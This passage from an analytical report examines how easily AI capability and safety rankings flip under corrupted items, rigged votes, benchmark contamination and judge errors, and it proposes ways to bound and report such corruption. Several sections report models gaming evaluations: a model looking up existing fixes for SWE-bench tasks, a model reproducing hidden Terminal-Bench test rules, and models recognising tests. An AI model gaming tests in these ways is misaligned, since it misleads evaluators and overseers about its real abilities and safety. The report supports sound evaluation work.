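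In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) looks for the source of small gaps between models in individual test items. He gave 12 open models 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable settings, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and how the answer was read off. For neighbouring models in the ranking, an average of 95.7% of the gap came from unstable questions, those on which at least one of the two models' results changed with the settings. This is weak evidence that the ranking depends on the settings, because nearly all the questions were unstable and so account for roughly their proportional share of the gap. In the four pairs that differed on exactly one stable question, only 75 to 158 questions were stable, at most about 4% of the total. Stronger evidence is that four of the 12 models came first under at least one setting.

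One could object that overturning a lead of two or three votes proves nothing, because a lead that small was never a finding. Chatbot Arena partly allows for this by also publishing ranks based on confidence intervals, in which one model counts as better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Several models can then share first place.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues apply a similar standard to the reversal itself, requiring the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this standard took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the two models' ranks. On Chatbot Arena, the number of reversed votes needed rose from 1 to 12, and the number of removed votes from 2 to 19. Even so, reversing up to 5% of the votes was enough to meet the standard in all seven datasets, and reversing less than 0.25% was enough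 in five of them.

For each dataset, these figures come from a test on two nearly tied models with adjacent ranks, which on Chatbot Arena were 22nd and 23rd. They show that 12 false votes can turn a near-tie into an apparently clear win for the wrong model. They do not describe first place or show that a dozen votes can overturn a well-established order.

Huang and colleagues provide a better test of an established lead. On WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone in the interval-based ranking. Ending its sole lead required removing 160 votes (1.5%), while changing the ordinary ranking required removing 18. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes (0.05%) changed which models shared first place. The objection is therefore right about the two GPT-4 previews, which readers should treat as tied. Confidence intervals make a ranking harder to change, but they account only for sampling error,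 so a small share of well-placed false votes can still change which intervals overlap.

An attacker on a live site cannot delete other people's votes but can add new ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank even with about 1.7 million genuine votes already in the data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could alter an undefended leaderboard. It also reports work with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences such as logins and bot tests, which make an attack much more expensive.

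### The same test on a ranking by failure rate

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 harmful requests. Model A fails on 20 of them and model B on 40, so A ranks as safer by two percentage points. The next table divides the requests by outcome.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 955 | 25 |
| A fails | 5 | 15 |

Only the 30 requests on which the models differ affect the gap. If both outcomes are false on one of the 25 requests that only B failed, correcting them removes a failure from B and adds one to A, so the gap shrinks by two. Correcting ten such requests leaves both models with 30 failures, and correcting an eleventh makes B the safer model. Ten requests are 1% of the test, and the general rule for comparing two failure rates gives the same limit under replacement corruption.

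Each item's effect on the gap is known exactly here, so no approximation is needed. The number of items that must be altered depends on the kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Items needed for a tie | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse both models' outcomes | 10 | The scoring rule for an item is the wrong way round |
| Reverse one model's outcome | 20 | The item leaked into one model's training data |
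| Remove the item | 20 | The evaluator drops suspect items |

A single faulty scoring rule can cause both false outcomes in a double reversal. The AIR-Bench prompt that rewarded models for misunderstanding slang partly worked this way. If ten scoring rules were wrong at random, however, nearly all of them would apply to requests that both models passed, so both failure rates would rise by about one point and the gap between them would hardly change.

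Double reversals that favour A can only be among the 25 requests that B alone failed, so an evaluator can rule them out by rereading both models' responses to those 25. This check would not find every leaked item. If A passed a request only because it had memorised it, and B passed it without having memorised it, the check would miss the item because it is among the 955 that both passed.

The ranking in this example is also statistically significant. For shared items, the standard error of the gap is √(25 + 5 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or 0.54 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Five double reversals would cut the gap to one point and move the lower end of the interval just below zero. An evaluator who wants to claim a significant difference, not just a lead, can therefore tolerate at most four double reversals.

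When more models are ranked, the security of first place depends on the leader's margin over its closest rival. If a third model failed on 22 requests, reversing both its result and A's on a single request could bring it level with A.

### When whole datasets are compromised

Many benchmarks average the scores from several datasets, and a developer could train on some of them to move up the ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer would need to train on to put a given model first. For a plain average, the count works much as it does for items. The developer starts with the dataset on which the model has most to gain, then takes the next largest gain, and so on until the total covers the model's deficit.

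The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need on two capability benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. This assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score on that dataset to 100%, which favors the developer.

| Method of combining scores | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
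| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over datasets. It is the hardest to manipulate because a perfect score on one dataset counts for no more than a narrow win. The median, despite its high breakdown point, does slightly worse than the average on BIG-Bench Hard. A safety evaluator would have to weigh the win rate's robustness against two drawbacks. It ignores the size of differences, so failing on 30% of requests in some category looks no worse than failing on 3% if the models rank in the same order. It also depends on which other models are compared, so adding a weak model can change the scores of the rest.

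### Published tests of safety rankings

No published study appears to have removed or reversed single items on a safety leaderboard to see when the model rankings change. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for capability leaderboards. It uses an automated audit to find faulty tasks in five benchmarks, removes them, and finds that scores change enough to matter for rankings. The most similar safety work changes the judge or the test settings instead of the items.

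In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, then had one judge model grade them under 12 different wordings of its instructions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate with every wording, although that rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The middle of the ranking was less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate was 2.1 points lower than GLM-5's with one wording and 1.8 points higher with another.

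The item count helps explain the pattern. On 400 requests, a gap of 1.8 points is about seven failures, so four double reversals would erase it. MiniMax M2 was the safest or joint safest model under every wording, and DeepSeek V3 was always at least 12.7 points behind it. Erasing a 12.7-point gap would take about 26 double reversals, or more than 6% of the test.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied settings such as the prompt template and the scoring method for three small open models. On all five of their alignment benchmarks, some change of settings reversed the order of at least two models. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, different settings could produce all six possible orders of the models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines verdicts that a judge marked as ambiguous. On three safety tests, including HarmBench, model rankings changed substantially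 depending on how these verdicts were treated. Rankings were fairly stable on Simple Safety Tests, where few verdicts were ambiguous.

Safety tests can also rank models differently when nothing is wrong with their items. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of 12 models on four tests of AI agents. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, no better than for random rankings. Most of the tests had only 50 samples per model, so sampling error may explain some of the disagreement. The tests also cover different risks, such as obeying harmful requests and following instructions hidden in a document, and a model that is good at avoiding one can be bad at avoiding another.

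## Estimating and limiting the corrupted fraction

Every bound and breakdown point depends on a limit on the corrupted fraction ε, and an evaluator cannot determine that limit from the test's results alone. The evaluator can look for evidence by comparing the test score with a score on fresh items or by checking a random sample of items by hand. They can also design the test so that few items become corrupted.

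### What a gap in scores can show

Suppose a model answers 76% of a published test correctly but 60% of new questions of the same kind. If the new questions are sound and equally difficult, the model's true accuracy is 60% and corruption has raised the published score by 16 points. Replacing a fraction ε of the items can change the score by at most ε, so at least 16% of the published items must be corrupted.

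The real share of corrupted items may be much larger, because some have no effect and others cancel each other out. If leaks produced false successes on 20% of the items and wrong answer keys produced false failures on 4%, the gap would still be 16 points.

The minimum is also higher if the items leaked at random. The model would have answered 60% of the leaked items correctly anyway, so only the other 40% can raise its score, and a 16-point gap requires a leak of at least 40% of the test. In general, if q is the published score and p the lower score on fresh items, Huber contamination requires

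ε ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

A small drop in score after correcting for corrupted items does not show that few items are corrupted. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, but dropping those items lowered its score by less than two points. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes a similar case from an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 found existing fixes online for 63% of the software tasks it passed, but its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor removed access to them. If its original score was 80%, it looked up the answers to about half of all tasks but needed to do so for far fewer.

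A gap can therefore rule out a proposed limit on ε but cannot confirm one. An evaluator who assumed that at most 4% of items were corrupted has to abandon that limit after finding a 16-point gap, but a gap of zero would not show that the limit was right. The gap is more informative if corruption can only push the score in one direction, because it then equals the share of items whose outcomes changed, and the replacement bounds require only that share. This assumption is risky for refusal tests, where a leak may either add or hide failures.

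If an evaluator has a reliable score for a model on fresh items, they should simply report it. An estimate of the corrupted fraction ε is more useful for models that nobody has tested on fresh items, but ε can differ greatly between models. When Cursor compared pass rates in a standard and a stricter test environment, Opus 4.8 scored 9.1 points lower in the stricter one and the older Opus 4.6 scored 0.3 points lower, both at maximum effort.

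### Equal difficulty and enough items

If the fresh items are harder than the published ones, the difference in difficulty causes part of the gap. For example, if the fresh items would lower any model's score by 6 points, a 16-point gap implies a minimum ε of only 10%. Evaluators can estimate the difference in difficulty by running models older than the published test on both sets, since those models cannot have seen either.

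Sampling error affects both scores. For separate sets of n₁ and n₂ items, the standard error of the gap is

√( q(1 − q)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ ).

Sampling error is a serious obstacle when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of 1,000 published requests and 2% of 1,000 fresh ones, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the data are consistent with no corruption. The evaluator needs about 2,300 requests in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

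A paired test also misses any corruption that affects both sets equally. If the judge overlooks half of all unsafe responses, both measured failure rates are half what they should be, and so is the gap between them. The same applies if the model recognises both sets as tests.

### The TruthfulQA replica

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to meet these conditions, although their results are now dated. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They called the new set a "retro-holdout", meaning a substitute for questions that the test's creators could have kept hidden. Some of the 20 models they tested scored up to 16 points higher on the published questions than on the new ones.

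Haimes and colleagues accepted the replica only after four checks found no significant difference from the original. Models older than TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets, and the questions in the two sets were similar in meaning. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who tried to pick the new question out of three succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly below chance.

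These checks cannot prove that the sets are equally difficult. The three older models' scores differed between the sets by 1.2 to 3.3 points, with margins of error of 2.8 to 8 points, so the checks could have missed a difference of several points. The headline figure of 16 points is also the largest of 20 noisy estimates, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Haimes and colleagues found the same checks harder to run on GSM1k, another team's replica of GSM8K, because that team had released only 50 questions. Their classifier distinguished these from GSM8K's questions slightly but significantly better than chance, so a gap between scores on the two tests may partly reflect differences in the questions.

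For three models, the TruthfulQA gaps can be compared with an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong answer option in each question and counted how often the model filled it in word for word.

| Model | Gap in scores | Options reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 points | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 points | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 points | 15% |

The model with the largest gap reproduced the fewest options. If the GPT-3.5 gap comes entirely from corruption, at least 13.1% of the items were corrupted, which is more than the word-for-word check found. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies may have used different versions of them.

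The replica is valid only for models whose training data end before January 2024, when parts of the replica appeared online. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by AI models, notes that some reference answers in the original TruthfulQA are wrong or outdated. A good replica does not expose such errors, because Haimes and colleagues advise its writers to include similar mistakes at a similar rate. A model then loses points on both sets, and the gap between its two scores stays the same.

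### MaxxBench and hidden test rules

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, modifies 89 existing tasks from the coding test DeepSWE instead of adding new ones. It changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and grading to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

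DeepSWE was itself an attempt to avoid contamination. According to the research group Epoch AI, its creators wrote all 113 tasks from scratch, and agents work on them without internet access. But the tasks were already public when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a few days after MaxxBench (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It is unknown whether the model's training data included them.

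If corruption explains Kimi's whole drop of 15.8 points, at least 14 of the 89 original tasks were corrupted, or about 44 if the corruption was random. There are three reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- **Sampling error.** Treating the two versions as separate samples of 89 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 28 points for Kimi, and one that just includes zero for DeepSeek. The true intervals are probably narrower, because the tasks come in matched pairs and the models attempted each one several times.
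- **Difficulty.** A modified task may simply be harder. The similar drops for the two models fit this explanation, but they also fit the theory that both models knew the original tasks.
- **Interference.** A model that remembers the original task may follow its old requirements and fail a modified version that it could otherwise have solved. One leaked task can then add a false success to one score and a false failure to the other. In that case, as few as 7.9% of the tasks need to have leaked.

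Running an older model on both versions would help separate these explanations. If its score also fell by 10 points, most of Kimi's drop would be due to difficulty.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides more direct evidence of leakage. It grades agents with hidden rules that the instructions do not always state. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Following an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, *Benchleaking* used a judge model to look for such cases. The judge found them in 9 of 63 tasks (14%) when Kimi K3.1 Pro worked normally and in 34 of 66 (52%) when it was prompted to list its instructions. The rates for the earlier Kimi K3 were 2% and 9%.

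These counts do not require two sets matched for difficulty, but they vary greatly with the search method. Someone who ran only the first search might have set ε at about 14%, which would be far too low if most of the cases the second search found are real leaks.

### Contamination sensitivity

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to look for signs of contamination without writing new questions. One copy of a model passes a multiple-choice question to a second copy, which must answer from that message alone. In the noisy version, one to nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant text, and the answering copy sees all the results together. Song and colleagues argue that noise should not help on a clean test. If scores rise, the fragments may have prompted the model to recall the original question.

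In a test of 12 models on 100 questions, five models scored higher with one noisy copy of each question than with the full question, and ten did with eight copies. Across all the models, using nine noisy copies changed 180 answers from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, a net gain of about five percentage points.

Chance could explain part of this. If noise made no difference, about half of the models would still beat their original score, and ten or more out of 12 would do so about 2% of the time. Such a result is less surprising when it comes from the highest of nine settings. All nine settings are also compared with the same original score for each model, so one unlucky run on the full questions can make every noisy setting look better. The largest gain, 26 points for Qwen3.5-35B, is too large to be chance.

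Even a real gain could have causes other than memory of the test. Nine rewordings give the model more text to work with, may restore details that a single message lost, and may contain hints from copies that worked out the answer. Song and colleagues assume these effects are small. They could test this assumption by repeating the experiment on newly written questions, where a similar gain would rule out memory of the test as the main cause.

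The method also does not estimate ε. A gain of 26 points shows how strongly a model reacts to the rewording, not how many of the 100 questions leaked. The method may be most useful for choosing which models to test first on fresh items.

### Upper limits from random checks

Paired tests and searches for memorised text give lower limits on ε, but the bounds require an upper limit. An evaluator can estimate an upper limit for faults that a person can see, such as a wrong verdict, by checking a random sample of items. If reviewers examine n items and find no faults, the 95% upper limit on the faulty share is about 3/n, by the same rule as for a test with no failures.

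A clean sample of 300 items limits the faulty share to 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a clean sample of 3,000, which is expensive but possible for an important claim.

Evaluators cannot tell whether an item leaked by reading it. A developer who has inserted known items into the training data can estimate how many others leaked, but an outside evaluator usually cannot. The practical alternative is to prevent leaks.

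### Hidden items

The simplest precaution is to keep the items secret. AILuminate, from MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language, so developers can practise without seeing the test items.

The split also allows a large paired test if both halves are equally difficult. At a failure rate of about 1%, 12,000 prompts in each half are enough to detect a gap of about 0.25 percentage points. But training on the practice prompts may improve a model's results on both halves without making it safer in ordinary use, because the hidden prompts cover the same 12 kinds of hazard in a similar style.

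MLCommons awards its top grade, "Excellent", to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses (fewer than 12 in 12,000). Suppose a system has four recorded violations. Eight missed violations would bring it to the limit, so the grade has a breakdown point of 0.067%. After allowing for sampling error, the grade can tolerate only one missed violation. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent missed violations, and automated judges identify the violations, so their mistakes could easily determine the grade.

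Hidden test items can leak during evaluation. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model means sending every prompt to the company that runs it. The company could record the prompts and later train on them, so evaluators have to keep replacing the items or limit how often each model sees them. Scale AI's private SEAL leaderboards exclude models that may have seen the prompts this way.

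Repeated testing can also distort a score without revealing any item. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. If 27 equally good versions each take a test with independent sampling errors, the best result will average about two standard errors better than the true rate. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring developers to publish all of them, would prevent this.

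### Fresh and generated items

Evaluators can also write items after a model's training ends. In an early example that Truong and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. A gap this large is convincing even with 20 problems.

New test items become contaminated quickly once they are public. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped recommending it 18 months later, calling it increasingly contaminated (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

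Musawi and Lu (*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, 2025) add that outsiders must rely on a developer's claim about when training ended, because a company may keep training a model after the stated date. Writing new items is also laborious, and keeping their difficulty constant is hard.

Their alternative is to generate items from a rule, so that there are too many to memorise. They use the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4o correctly encoded or decoded 82% of English texts with a shift of three, the version most common online, but only 40% with a shift of six. With nonsense words and a shift of three, its accuracy was 16%.

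Musawi and Lu attribute these differences to memory of common examples. Nonsense words may also be harder because a model can use its knowledge of English to correct a mistake in a real word. Either way, knowing old items helps little with new ones.

Few safety tests fit such a simple rule. An evaluator could generate thousands of harmful requests from templates, but a model might learn to recognise the templates. A low failure rate on new requests from those templates would then be weak evidence of how the model handles requests from real users.

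### The double-blind pilot

A test can also leak while it is running. Outside evaluators have usually had to trust a developer with their prompts, or the developer has had to trust them with the model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid both. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial on a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

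The model processes the prompts inside a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its own material stays private, so the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the prompts. Contracts and promises not to keep records already offered some protection, but they relied on trust.

The announcement gives no scores, so it does not show whether secrecy changed any result. The design prevents the test from leaking new items, but it can't remove items that leaked earlier or came from public documents. It also does not correct faulty scoring rules or stop a model from recognising a test. For the result to apply to the model the public uses, someone has to confirm that it is the same as the sealed model.

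### Private content and public design

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from finding faults in its items. Readers had to inspect the tests to discover the GSM8K grader that rejected "$7.00" and the AIR-Bench prompt that rewarded misunderstanding. Secrecy may therefore reduce the number of leaked items but leave more wrong answers and bad scoring rules in place.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private, including the prompts, answer keys and exact scoring rules, while publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this approach on the SAT, an American college admission test whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

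Truong and colleagues argue, partly from economic models, that developers who know exactly what a test rewards can work on that alone, while uncertainty forces them to spread their effort. They acknowledge that this depends on the models' assumptions, and that openness can be better when developers respond by making real improvements.

Public design also helps expose conflicts of interest. Scale AI, for example, sells training data and runs private leaderboards, so its customers' models could benefit if the training data resemble the test. Outsiders cannot check for this without seeing both the training data and the test.

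Opponents of hidden test items argue that keeping any part of a test hidden favours people with special access, and that evaluators should deal with leaks by constantly adding new public items. Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all of its prompts and results, which lets anyone check them but also lets developers train on them.

A public design alone would not have revealed the faulty items in GSM8K or AIR-Bench. An evaluator could address this by letting independent reviewers check a random sample of the private items and by publishing items once they are no longer in use.

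### A format for reporting

A safety report can present all this information briefly. The next table shows an invented example for a test with hidden prompts.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | 60 failures on 12,000 hidden prompts, or 0.50% |
| Sampling error | Standard error 0.06 points, 95% interval 0.37% to 0.63% |
| Comparison with published prompts | 36 failures on 12,000, or 0.30% |
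| Main claim | The failure rate is below 1% |
| Breakdown point, replacement | 0.50%, or 0.37% after allowing for sampling error |
| Breakdown point, Huber contamination | 50%, or 37% after allowing for sampling error |
| Evidence about ε | Reviewers reread 600 random responses that the judge had passed and found no missed failures |

The model did 0.2 points better on the published prompts than on the hidden ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.36). If the two sets are equally difficult, some published prompts are probably corrupted, which is a good reason to base the claim on the hidden ones.

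The report should then give bounds for several values of ε so that readers can choose the value they find credible. These bounds include sampling error.

| Assumed limit on ε | True rate, replacement | True rate, Huber contamination | Is "below 1%" supported under replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% to 0.63% | 0.37% to 0.63% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.27% to 0.73% | 0.27% to 0.63% | Yes |
| 0.3% | 0.07% to 0.93% | 0.07% to 0.63% | Yes |
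| 0.5% | 0 to 1.13% | 0 to 0.63% | No |
| 1% | 0 to 1.63% | 0 to 0.63% | No |

The 600 clean responses put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the judge's missed failures. This is above the breakdown point of 0.37%, so the evidence does not yet support the claim under replacement, even though the recorded failure rate is only half the claimed limit.

The developer could have reviewers read more responses. If 1,500 were clean, the limit on missed failures would fall to 0.2%, and the claim could still hold if about 20 leaked prompts also hid failures. Alternatively, the developer could claim only that the failure rate is below 1.5%. The 600 responses already read would support that claim even if about 45 leaked prompts also hid failures.
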